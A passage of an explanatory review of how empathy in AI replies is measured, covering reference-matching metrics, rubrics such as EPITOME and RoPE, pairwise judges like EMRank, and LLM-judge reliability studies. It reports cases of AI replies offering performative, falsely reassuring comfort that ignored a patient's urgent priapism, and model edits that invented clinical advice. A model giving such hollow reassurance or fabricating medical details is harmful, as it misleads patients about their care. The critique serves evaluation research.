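The annotators rejected one answer for lacking the folder, yet it scores higher than an answer that includes the folder, because the robot in the second answer chose the wrong kind of cup. The three metrics also leave out what the robot says to the person, which is sometimes most of the kindness it offers.

### EmpathyAgent's results

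Chen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 of their 1,000 test samples. The results are dated, but they show how the metrics behave.

| Model | Understanding, BLEU-4 | Understanding, CIDEr | Understanding, BERTScore | Planning, BLEU-4 | Actions from video, Overlap | Actions from text, Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 8.8 | 0.622 | 12.0 | 27.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4-vision | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.615 | 6.4 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
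| GPT-4-turbo | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.612 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.576 | 2.6 | 17.2 | Not reported |

GPT-4o scored highest on understanding and planning by every metric, but its BLEU-4 score for understanding was only 5.3 out of 100. A low score is expected because matching the reference partly depends on guessing details that GPT-4-turbo invented, such as the lawyer's day in court. Planning scores are probably higher because the plans have to reuse the wording of a fixed list.

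The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On understanding, the small open model LLaVA beat both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4-vision on CIDEr, but lost to both on the other five metrics that Chen and colleagues report. They do not explain this, but CIDEr gives rare phrases a lot of weight, so a few chance matches in 100 samples might be enough. The comparison was also uneven, because the GPT models saw one in every five frames of the video and LLaVA saw only the middle frame.

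When the models were given the video, GPT-4-vision scored highest on actions, beating GPT-4-turbo by 3 points on Overlap but by less than 1 on LCS. When they were given a text description of the video instead, GPT-4-turbo led the untrained models with 40.0. It had an advantage because it had also written the reference answers, although it had access to the scenario when it did so. Even so, it reproduced less than half of its own choices, and the rest of its answers were probably not unkind.

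### Training on the answers

Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the preferred answers from the 9,000 training samples. With text input, its Overlap rose from 0.7 to 55.9, well above GPT-4-turbo's 40.0. They take this as evidence that training on the benchmark makes a model more empathetic.

Some of the gain must be real, because Llama mostly did nothing but make a short remark before training and carried out sensible actions afterwards. But the same models wrote and chose both the training answers and the test answers. A model trained on such answers learns which actions GPT-4-turbo tends to choose, how many it usually lists and which of two near-identical labels it picks. Learning these patterns raises Overlap without requiring any understanding of the person.

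A robot that brought everybody a mug of water and a book, whoever they were and whatever had happened, would score 0.4, 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5 against the five published examples of preferred answers. That averages 48 out of 100, which is higher than GPT-4-turbo's result on the full benchmark. Five examples are far too few to estimate the robot's score on that benchmark, and the mug and the book were chosen with the answers already known. But Chen and colleagues report no fixed-answer baseline, and without one it is hard to say how much of the 55.9 reflects attention to the individual.

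As an outside check, ten people compared the trained Llama's answers with GPT-4-turbo's on ten samples. They preferred Llama's overall, as did GPT-4o, but ten samples are very few. GPT-4o's preference is also not independent evidence, because its prompt contained the same five worked examples it had used to choose the reference answers.

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama using a separate model that had learned to predict which answer in each pair was preferred. This method scored only 23.8. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that the separate model needed more training. It would also make sense for direct imitation to score higher when the metric measures resemblance to a reference answer.

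*The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether imitating reference replies helps in trauma support. The researchers built 10,000 short exchanges between a chatbot and invented people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference replies, and a clinical psychologist reviewed them. The researchers trained eight small models on these replies. Scores on BLEU-like metrics and BERTScore generally rose, though not consistently. But when 116 people rated the replies, the original version of a model beat the trained version in 26 comparisons and lost in 22.

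The raters preferred Claude's own replies in 72 of 96 comparisons with the small models, so bad references were not the cause. BN and colleagues suggest that the small models picked up a habit of affirming everything. A model can easily learn to tell people that their feelings are valid, which will match many of the references, but learning when this helps is harder. A model that says it whether or not it helps has learned performative empathy.

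### EmpatheticDialogues and an early warning

Scoring empathy against a reference answer owes a lot to EmpatheticDialogues, the collection of conversations that inspired Chen and colleagues. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 people in the United States to produce it. One person picked an emotion from a short list, described a time they had felt it, and then told a stranger about it in a chat. The stranger saw neither the emotion label nor the description and had to respond based only on the chat. The collection contains 24,850 conversations covering 32 emotions, from "proud" to "terrified".

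To test a model, Rashkin and colleagues gave it the conversation so far and had it write the listener's next line. They compared that line with what the human listener had said, using the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. They also had people rate, from 1 to 5, how well each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, so readers can check whether BLEU correlates with human ratings.

At first, BLEU scores and human ratings of empathy rose together. A model trained on Reddit conversations scored 5.0 on BLEU and 2.3 on empathy, and further training on EmpatheticDialogues raised these to 6.3 and 3.3. Rashkin and colleagues then gave the model a one-word guess at the speaker's emotion. BLEU fell to 4.4, lower than before the EmpatheticDialogues training, while the empathy rating stayed at about 3.2. A researcher who saw only the BLEU scores would have concluded that the guess made the model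 much worse, but the raters found no clear difference in empathy.

Rashkin and colleagues knew this might happen because Liu and colleagues had published a warning two years earlier. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one picked at random, three chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, and the researchers compared these ratings with each metric's scores. The replies ranged from nonsense to perfectly good, which should have made them easy to score.

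| | Rank correlation with human ratings, Twitter | Rank correlation with human ratings, Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric put the replies in the same order as the raters. None of the metrics' correlations on Ubuntu is distinguishable from zero. The raters agreed closely with each other, so disagreement about quality does not explain the metrics' failure. The BLEU-4 correlation on Twitter is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four replies scored meaningfully above zero and the correlation came from the small constant that the program adds to avoid zeros.

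In one example, someone writes that they have never felt sadder, and a friend asks why. The sad person says it is a long story, asks whether the friend really wants to hear it, and thanks them for caring. The friend replies that they have all day and don't mind listening, while a program replies that it is "just so happy for you", with seven exclamation marks. People rated the program's reply badly, but metrics based on word meanings rated it highly, probably because they treat "happy" as similar to "welcome", a word in the friend's reply. Unlike BERTScore, these metrics ignored the context in which each word appeared.

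The study covers only 100 replies from each source, measures appropriateness rather than empathy, and uses one reference per conversation, although BLEU's inventors designed it for several. Liu and colleagues also thought that BLEU might do better where the range of valid answers is narrower. EmpathyAgent narrows that range to a list of 50 actions, so the poor results for chat may not carry over to Overlap. Chen and colleagues did not check whether Overlap follows people's ratings, so how closely the two agree is unknown.

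Researchers took the warning in different ways. *MoEL* (2019), a paper on a model with separate components for different emotions, states that BLEU is not a good measure of open-ended conversation but reports it anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *EmpDG*, dropped BLEU and instead reported the variety of the model's wording, its accuracy in naming the speaker's emotion, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the stored human reply is under the model (lower is better). Perplexity still treats the stored reply as the right one, and it was misleading in much the same way. Of the four models they compared, their own had the worst perplexity, 34.2, and the highest human rating for empathy, 3.58. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) was still questioning earlier work that relied on BLEU to measure empathy.

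### The case for references

Despite this record, reference-based metrics have real advantages. One team found that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than a judge model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are also repeatable and open to inspection. Anyone can read the reference answer and object to its details, whereas it is hard to know why a judge model gave a reply 7 and not 8.

References also protect against a judge's biases. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that automatic reference-free metrics favour output from their own underlying model and similar models, and can give lower scores to better text written by people. It recommends against using these metrics to measure progress.

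Two of these advantages need qualifying. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that good references are expensive to create and that writing them for conversation is not straightforward. Chen and colleagues avoided the expense by using language models, but EmpathyAgent's scores therefore measure closeness to the preferences of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Those preferences are at least visible and the same for every model tested.

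*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence in favour of matching. The study used 889 requests that people had made to chatbots, each with two replies and a record of which one the person preferred. Other language models wrote the reference replies. With five references, the preferred reply had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, whereas always picking the longer reply matched the person's preference 65.1% of the time. A judge model with 27 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, did only slightly better than BLEU (the paper reports 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another). Chang and colleagues also trained models to maximise BLEU, and people found them about as good as models trained with a judge.

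This result is much better than Liu and colleagues would have predicted, and the quality of the references explains a good part of it. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72%, while one from a very weak model gave 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer reply. Poor results with old references therefore do not prove that matching cannot work.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to empathy. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU worked by rewarding correct facts and proper formatting. If a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, a good reply and the reference both contain "6.1 billion" and two headings. There is no comparable fact that a reply to someone whose parent has died must contain. However, BLEU came closest to the judge models on writing and code, and writing tasks often have no single right answer either. The study did not test emotional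 support.

### Does a good response resemble the stored one?

All of these metrics assume that a response's similarity to the reference answer reflects its quality. This assumption fails when a good response differs from the reference or a bad one resembles it. The vacuuming robot is an invented example of a bad response that resembles the reference, and the cheerful reply to a sad friend, from Liu and colleagues, is a real one.

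In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) scored several systems' replies on EmpatheticDialogues against the human listeners' replies. Three annotators then rated the empathy of replies to 100 conversations.

| | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Human rating of empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE, a specialised empathy model | 2.41 | 0.859 | 3.04 |
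| BlenderBot, a general chatbot | 2.27 | 0.847 | 3.89 |

Both metrics score CASE above BlenderBot, although people found CASE clearly less empathetic. CASE had trained on these conversations and had presumably learned how their listeners write, as Llama learned GPT-4-turbo's habits. ChatGPT got the highest human rating, 4.64. Its BLEU-4 score ranged from 1.86 to 2.65 depending on how many sample conversations its prompt included, so a few examples of the listeners' style were enough to move it from below CASE to above it. BERTScore ranked ChatGPT above both other models in every setting. It seems able to detect some large differences in quality, but it could not be relied on to detect the gap between CASE and BlenderBot.

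The quality of the human replies also matters. In 2018, people rated the listeners' own replies 4.19 for empathy, above every model that Rashkin and colleagues tested, so those replies were a sensible target. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), however, raters gave replies written by people an average of 3.41 and GPT-4's replies 4.09. The studies used different writers and raters, so their scores can't be compared with each other, but the order within each study is clear. Once a model writes better replies than the people who supplied the references, a matching metric penalizes the improvement, while a word-for-word copy of the human reply would earn a perfect score.

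Storing several good answers would help with the first kind of failure. If EmpathyAgent scored each response against the closest reference, both of the "correct" answers in its prompt could earn full marks. But Liu and colleagues thought that word matching would need too many references to cover the reasonable replies in a conversation. A list of 50 actions is more manageable, and a benchmark could also treat a glass and a mug as the same thing with almost no extra work.

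In 2026, researchers still score empathy by matching replies to references, with better measures of meaning. *ER-EDF* (2026), a paper on spoken replies, reports that a metric based on BERTScore favored the same reply as human annotators in about 75% of pairs (82% on one collection of conversations and 69% on another), where guessing would give 50%. How strongly the metric favored a reply correlated only weakly with the annotators' choices (0.22). Resemblance to a reference therefore carries enough information about empathy to detect a large change averaged over many replies, but not enough to judge a single reply reliably.

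Tests of emotional support have largely moved to conversations of several turns, where matching a response against a reference answer cannot work. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three tests that centre on such conversations: SentientBench, EQBench3 and EMPA. In SentientBench, for example, a simulated user's feelings and intentions change as the conversation goes on. The user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so nobody can write the right responses to them in advance.

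## Scoring a response without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, a human or language-model judge can give a response one overall rating, score it on each criterion in a rubric, or compare two responses and pick the more empathetic one. These formats differ in what they can detect.

### One overall rating

Rashkin and colleagues collected human ratings of empathy of this kind. Averaged over many replies, such ratings can show that one system does better than another, but not why. A reply that scores 3 may be warm but miss the point, or accurate but cold.

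*Performance Evaluation Metrics for Empathetic LLMs* (2025) proposes a single score that programs calculate without a judge, and its formula makes this weakness easy to see:

Empathy score = 0.5 × emotion + 0.5 × relevance

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the reply relates in meaning to the user's message. Emotion is either 0 or 1, and is generally 1 if the reply has a positive tone, or a neutral tone with some detectable emotion. A warm but completely irrelevant reply scores 0.5 overall, as does a perfectly relevant reply with no emotion.

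The formula also assumes that empathetic replies tend to sound positive. This is based on two collections of empathetic conversations that are mostly positive in tone, which doesn't show that positive replies are mostly empathetic. "Congratulations!" is positive, but it isn't an empathetic reply to somebody who has just lost a job. To allow for replies that share a person's sadness, the formula counts a negative reply to a negative message as empathetic if a language model assigns it a low enough probability. The reason is that blunt factual replies tend to be more predictable, but an unexpected insult could also be improbable enough to count as empathetic.

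### EPITOME, a rubric for written replies

A rubric lets raters score different qualities separately. The best-known one for written support is EPITOME, which has three parts. Sharma and colleagues adapted it from scales for face-to-face therapy with the help of clinical psychologists. The examples below are all replies to a person who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack. The last column gives the share of about 10,000 real forum replies that raters placed at each level.

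| Criterion | Weak (1) | Strong (2) | Share scoring 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Hints at warmth or concern: "Everything will be fine" | Names the supporter's emotion: "I feel really sad for you" | 56% / 38% / 6% |
| Interpretations | Only claims to understand: "I understand how you feel" | Names the person's feeling, or describes a similar experience: "This must be terrifying" | 71% / 3% / 26% |
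| Explorations | Asks a generic question: "What happened?" | Asks about a specific feeling or experience: "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 76% / 9% / 15% |

Suppose a man posts that he has lost his job and can't face his family, and somebody replies, "Everything will be fine. You must feel so ashamed. What happened?" The reply scores 1 for emotional reaction, because it hints at concern without naming an emotion. It scores 2 for interpretation, because it names a feeling he did not mention. It scores 1 for exploration, because the question would suit any post. Asking "Are you dreading telling your wife?" instead would raise the exploration score to 2. Adding "Update your CV tonight" would not change the scores, since advice earns no credit.

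Scores like these show a supporter what a reply is missing, which a single rating cannot do. Sharma and colleagues built the rubric partly for this purpose, because supporters on these forums have no training. They also trained a model to apply the rubric and used it to score 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support network. Most supporters did not become more empathetic over time. More empathetic replies tended to get more positive feedback from the people who had asked for help, which is some evidence that the rubric measures something those people value.

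The rubric is much worse at detecting whether the empathy is specific to the person. Joining the three strong examples gives "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?", which would earn full marks as a reply to many different posts. Human raters read the original post, so they can mark down "terrifying" where nothing terrifying has happened. Programs that apply the rubric may not penalize the mismatch. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites research which found that models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote.

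The accuracy of such programs also needs a baseline for comparison. Sharma and colleagues' model matched the human label for explorations on TalkLife 86.9% of the time, but always answering "none" would have matched it 73.4% of the time, because most replies contain no explorations.

Adding more criteria doesn't always add more information. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) used seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, for Japanese conversations with people who have chronic illnesses. General empathy covers warmth and validation, while emotion-specific empathy covers whether the reply identifies the patient's exact emotion and responds to it. This distinction is sensible, and EPITOME's stock phrases blur it. But when people rated four models, the average scores on the two criteria were within 0.12 points of each other for three of them. Those models may have been about equally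 good at both, or raters may have formed one overall impression of each reply and based both scores on it.

Scores on a fixed scale can also reach the maximum. The LLM judge that She and colleagues used gave OpenAI's o3-pro a perfect 5 on three criteria in all 100 conversations, while people gave it about 4. A better model could not have scored higher on those criteria with that judge.

### From the RoPE questionnaire to eight dimensions

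EmpathyAgent's rubric is adapted from RoPE (robotic perceived empathy), a questionnaire for people who have met a robot. Charrier, Rieger and colleagues published it in 2019. Eight of RoPE's 16 statements concern how well the robot understands the person, and the other eight concern how it responds. Agreeing with some statements, such as "the robot does not understand me", lowers the robot's score.

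RoPE has not been well tested. The HRI Scale Database's review of the questionnaire, *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024), reports that it meets 5 of 13 guidelines and that the RoPE paper includes no test of reliability or validity. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues later developed another questionnaire, the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, because they found no reliable and validated instrument for measuring how empathetic people find interactive systems. Basing a rubric on RoPE therefore does little to establish the rubric's validity.

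Chen and colleagues grouped RoPE's statements into dimensions, added one of their own, and wrote instructions for scoring a robot on each.

| Dimension | What it assesses | RoPE statements | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and dialogue association | Whether the robot grasps what the character is doing and means | 2 | All three |
| Individual understanding | Whether the response reflects the character's personality, job, hobbies, relationships and past | 2 | All three |
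| Emotional communication | Whether the robot recognises the character's feelings, cares about them and expresses a fitting emotion | 4 | All three |
| Coherence | Whether the response is consistent, including whether words and actions match | 1 (filler) | All three |
| Emotion regulation | Whether the robot comforts, encourages or praises in a way that suits the character | 3 | Planning, actions |
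| Helpfulness | Whether the robot effectively helps with what the character wants | 1 | Planning, actions |
| Adaptability | Whether the robot responds flexibly instead of by habit | 3 | Planning, actions |
| Legality | Whether the simulator can carry out the actions | None | Actions |

Emotion regulation, helpfulness and adaptability do not apply to scenario understanding, because describing a scene doesn't help anybody. For the same reason, the judge ignores whether the robot expresses an emotion at that stage. Legality applies only to the action challenge, where the model has to use the simulator's labels.

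GPT-4-turbo judges every dimension except legality. For each one, it writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number up to 10. A script checks legality, which is whether the simulator permits an action such as "switch on the radio". The script can look this up without error, whereas a language model might miss that a label is slightly wrong.

### What changes in the conversion

The most important change is that GPT-4-turbo answers the questions instead of a person. A person filling in RoPE decides whether the robot "appreciates exactly how the things I experience feel to me", which only that person can know. GPT-4-turbo has only a written record, so it has to infer how an invented character feels and then decide whether the robot inferred the same thing. If the robot and GPT-4-turbo both assume that a lawyer must be exhausted after work, the robot will score well even if the lawyer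 is cheerful.

The questionnaire measures perceived empathy, while the rubric measures expressed empathy as an outsider sees it. Barrett-Lennard found that the two often differ even for human therapists, so the rubric's scores cannot replace the questionnaire's, although the rubric and questionnaire have very similar wording.

The judge also sees much less of the robot than a person would. One RoPE statement reads, "no matter what I tell about myself, the robot acts just the same." A person could answer that after an afternoon with the robot, but one response to one scene cannot show whether the robot treats everybody alike. Chen and colleagues therefore tell the judge to watch for fixed habits, such as fetching a glass of water and turning on the radio. But their preferred answer for the coin-collecting lawyer includes a mug of water and the radio. A judge that followed the instruction closely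 might give that answer low marks, and give high marks to a robot with a habit not among the examples, such as bringing everybody coffee and a book.

The rubric has no counterpart for one of the 16 statements, "the robot knows when I want to talk and lets me do so." Chen and colleagues do not explain the omission, but their test ends after a single response, so the robot has no chance to listen.

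EmpathyAgent also changes the weighting. RoPE has four statements about emotional communication and one about helpfulness, but EmpathyAgent's overall average counts each dimension equally. Its coherence dimension comes from "The robot knows what it is doing," which Chen and colleagues list as a filler item, so this one statement counts as much as all four about emotional communication. Questionnaire designers normally add fillers to disguise what they are measuring and leave them out of the score.

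### EmpathyAgent's results

Chen and colleagues scored only GPT-4o and LLaVA this way, so these results are as dated as the reference-based ones. Each cell gives GPT-4o's score and then LLaVA's. The dimensions are listed in descending order of GPT-4o's score, starting with actions.

| Dimension | Actions | Planning | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | 9.97 / 9.46 | – | – |
| Emotion regulation | 8.43 / 7.91 | 7.09 / 4.96 | – |
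| Helpfulness | 8.08 / 7.35 | 5.76 / 4.95 | – |
| Coherence | 7.41 / 7.09 | 5.51 / 4.58 | 8.57 / 7.96 |
| Action and dialogue association | 7.00 / 6.10 | 4.77 / 4.10 | 8.21 / 7.25 |
| Emotional communication | 6.69 / 6.36 | 5.16 / 4.04 | 7.46 / 6.56 |
| Adaptability | 6.19 / 5.31 | 4.50 / 3.49 | – |
| Individual understanding | 5.69 / 5.39 | 4.63 / 3.92 | 6.91 / 6.64 |
| Overall average | 7.43 / 6.87 | 5.35 / 4.29 | 7.79 / 7.10 |

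GPT-4o scored higher than LLaVA on every dimension at every stage. The averages for actions overstate how well both models did, because they include legality, the score for using permitted labels, on which both models got nearly full marks. Without legality, GPT-4o's average falls from 7.43 to 7.07 and LLaVA's from 6.87 to 6.50.

Both models were weakest in individual understanding and adaptability. On actions, GPT-4o scored 8.43 for emotion regulation but only 5.69 for individual understanding, so the judge found its responses comforting but not very personal. A robot that comforted everyone in the same way would probably show this pattern, which a single overall rating would have hidden. The adaptability scores are harder to interpret because the warning about water and radios may have lowered them.

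The planning scores are oddly low, since a model that plans badly is unlikely to act well. GPT-4o scored 5.76 for helpfulness on plans and 8.08 on actions. The format probably explains much of the gap. Chen and colleagues told the models to leave explanations and specific dialogue out of their plans, whereas every action response ends with something said to the person, so the judge could reward kind words only in the action challenge. If this is right, a good part of the high score for actions comes from what the robot said rather than what it did. Scoring the same action lists again without the closing remark would test this.

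### Choosing between two responses

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two replies to the same person and picks the more empathetic one. This can reveal a small difference between two good replies that would both get 5 out of 5, but it can't show whether either reply is good, because one of two bad replies still wins. The choice alone also doesn't show why the judge preferred that reply.

EMRank is a pairwise metric that compares the empathy of two replies to a medical message. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, Luo, Warren and colleagues (2024) collected 491 messages that men with prostate cancer had sent to the Mayo Clinic, along with the physicians' replies. GPT-4 wrote another reply to each message, and Meta's LLaMA judged which of the two was more empathetic. LLaMA judged each pair with no worked examples, with one, and with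 three, and the final verdict was the majority vote.

Three men who had undergone the same surgery judged 70 of the pairs without knowing who had written each reply. Their majority vote went to GPT-4's reply 73% of the time, while EMRank's combined vote went to it 92% of the time. The metric's correlation with the patients' judgments was low, at 0.23 with one worked example and 0.20 with three. The combined vote's correlation was somewhat higher.

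Some of the disagreement came from LLaMA, but the three patients also agreed with one another slightly less than expected by chance (−0.15, where 0 is chance), so their majority verdict was an unreliable standard for any judge to match.

In one case, the patients found a physician's reply more empathetic than GPT-4's, while every version of EMRank chose GPT-4's. The physician had told a patient that his sleeping pill could be contributing to his priapism, a prolonged erection that can need urgent treatment, and that he should stop taking it. GPT-4's reply discussed his sleep, did not mention the priapism, and told him not to worry because "we'll work together to find a solution". This reassurance was close to performative empathy, since the reply did not address the urgent problem. LLaMA's written reasoning listed offering hope as a strength of the reply.

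### Allowing ties

EMRank requires the judge to choose between two replies even when they are equally empathetic. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) added a third option, "both responses are equally empathetic", to make 3-EMRank. They tested it on 163 messages from prostate cancer patients, again with three patients as the human judges, who could also choose a tie. They report an alignment with the patients of 0.57 with Qwen3 as the judge and 0.55 with Llama 3, compared with 0.23 for EMRank.

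The improvement may be real, but more than the tie option changed. The judges were newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the AI replies instead of GPT-4. The 0.23 is a correlation, but the paper does not say how the new alignment scores were calculated, so the numbers may not be comparable. Running the same judge on the same replies with and without the tie option would show how much it contributes.

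How much the option matters also depends on the judge. The researchers had models edit the physicians' replies to make them more empathetic, using either a simple instruction or a stricter one that forbade new medical facts, new advice and false reassurance. They then compared the two versions. The judges split as follows on Gemini's edits.

| Judge | Simple edit more empathetic | Strict edit more empathetic | Tie or no clear answer |
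|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 17.2% | 27.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 | 65.0% | 27.6% | 7.4% |

Qwen3 rated about half of the pairs as ties and leaned towards the strict edits in the rest. Llama 3 rarely chose a tie and clearly favored the simple edits. If the ties were left out, the judges would seem to disagree about which edit was better, even though Qwen3 often rated the two as equal. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues checked some of these pairs themselves and agreed with Qwen3 that the replies were about equally empathetic. They also conclude that stricter instructions consistently make replies seem less empathetic, but Qwen3's verdicts on Gemini's edits contradict this.

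The judge's instructions in 3-EMRank don't define empathy, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A judge using EPITOME has to look for specific things in a reply, but a model judging for 3-EMRank applies whatever notion of empathy it learned in training, which may differ between models.

Choosing the more empathetic of two replies also doesn't show whether that reply is safe. Llama's edits under the simple instruction beat the physicians' originals in at least 94% of comparisons with either judge, but two urologists who reviewed 163 such edits found possible fabrications or clinical errors in 32 of them, such as follow-up appointments that the physician had never recommended. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues therefore scored factual accuracy separately. When Gemini was told to be extremely empathetic instead of just empathetic, the share of medical facts in its edits that came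 from the physician's reply fell from 91% to 78%.

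## Whether language models can judge empathy

LLM judges supplied many of the scores described so far. GPT-4-turbo graded the robots in EmpathyAgent, for example, and LLaMA chose between physicians' replies and GPT-4's. The usual case for trusting such judges has three premises:

- Experts agree with each other about which replies communicate empathy.
- Language models agree with the experts.
- A judge that agrees with experts is measuring the same thing as they are.

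There is fairly good evidence that experts agree with each other on many questions about empathy and that models agree with the experts. The case that this agreement shows models can measure empathy is much weaker.

### Three experts and 200 conversations

In February 2026, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues published the most thorough test of agreement, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Experts, crowd workers and language models rated the same 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection came with its own framework, or set of questions for raters.

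| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between strangers about a bad experience | 3 | 1–5 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies on Reddit mental health forums | 3 | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to strangers' spoken accounts of a personal situation | 9 | 1–7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner who has trouble at work | 6 | 1–5 |

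Each expert and each model answered 21 questions, each for 50 conversations, giving 1,050 ratings. In total, the three experts gave 3,150 ratings, the three models gave 3,150, and the crowd workers gave 2,844. Two of the experts were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three are co-authors of the paper. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. They performed similarly, so the main results use only Gemini.

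Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A two-point disagreement on the scale counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The standard for the models was how well the experts agreed with each other. No reply has an objectively correct empathy score, and if two experts disagree about a reply, no model can match both. The more common approach treats the experts' rating as the truth and counts exact matches. If the experts answered 6, a model that answers 5 is then as wrong as one that answers 1, and exact matches are harder on longer scales. Measured by F1, which also depends on exact matches, the experts themselves averaged 63.9 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, although they agreed better on Perceived Empathy when measured by weighted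 kappa.

The experts' figure in the table is the median across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median rating with Gemini's rating and with the crowd's average rating.

| What the question asks about | Framework | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | .76 | .76 | .51 |
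| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | .70 | .69 | .37 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | .69 | .86 | .43 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | .69 | .66 | .33 |
| Effort put into the reply | Perceived Empathy | .66 | .70 | .34 |
| Emotional support | Perceived Empathy | .59 | .75 | .33 |
| Whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six questions) | Perceived Empathy | .55–.65 | .45–.63 | .14–.20 |
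| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | .53 | .64 | .70 |
| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | .53 | .35 | .15 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | .49 | .23 | .56 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | .49 | .17 | .12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | .39 | .63 | .32 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | .28 | .27 | .35 |

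### Do the experts agree?

The experts agreed well on behaviour visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply shows understanding, which is the part closest to cognitive empathy. On EPITOME's interpretations, two experts agreed at .62, but the third agreed with them at only .26 and .29, so that expert probably read the question differently.

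The experts might have agreed more if they had received more training. They were given only a brief overview of each framework, and Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' level of agreement as a lower bound. They cite research in which trained raters using another scheme for rating supportive messages reached .73 on a similar measure.

The respectable figures for Perceived Empathy are also less informative than they look. On eight of its nine questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted at least 90% of the variation in that expert's ratings. The experts may have been repeating one general impression of each reply, so their nine answers are not independent evidence that they can recognise the parts of empathy.

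Matthew Groh, a co-author of the study, told Kellogg Insight that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is" (*Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?*, 2026). The data mostly support this. Across the 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of .67).

### Do the models agree with the experts?

The median agreement between Gemini and the experts was .60, compared with .58 between experts and .33 between the experts and the crowd, though another passage of the paper gives this last figure as .20. Northwestern University's press release, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as almost as good as human experts and much better than non-experts, which is fair for most of the questions.

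However, the comparison favours Gemini. The .58 measures agreement between one expert and another, while the .60 measures agreement between Gemini and the median of all three experts' ratings. The median is steadier than any one expert's rating because, when two experts agree and the third differs, it matches their rating. This probably explains how Gemini could agree with the experts on interpretations twice as well as they agreed with each other. Comparing Gemini with each expert separately would be fairer.

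Gemini also had more guidance, since its prompt contained several pages of advice on empathic listening and three sample conversations with expert scores. That is a sensible way to set up a judge, but a researcher who simply asks a model to rate empathy from 1 to 10 can't assume the same reliability.

The worst failure was in judging whether a reply dismissed emotions, where the experts agreed with each other at .49 and with Gemini at only .17. One dismissive reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. GPT-4o and Claude did no better than Gemini, and asking the models to reason before they answered did not help. This matters more than a low score on fluency would, because a judge that cannot recognise dismissal may pass replies that hurt people.

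The crowd workers also rated replies more generously than the experts did, on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. Many benchmarks check their LLM judges against crowd ratings, so a judge could pass even if it overrates replies as the crowd does.

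Human supporters wrote all the replies in the study, whereas benchmarks mostly use LLM judges to rate replies by other models. The study therefore does not show whether a judge favours prose that resembles its own. It also covers only text, so it does not test judges of audio.

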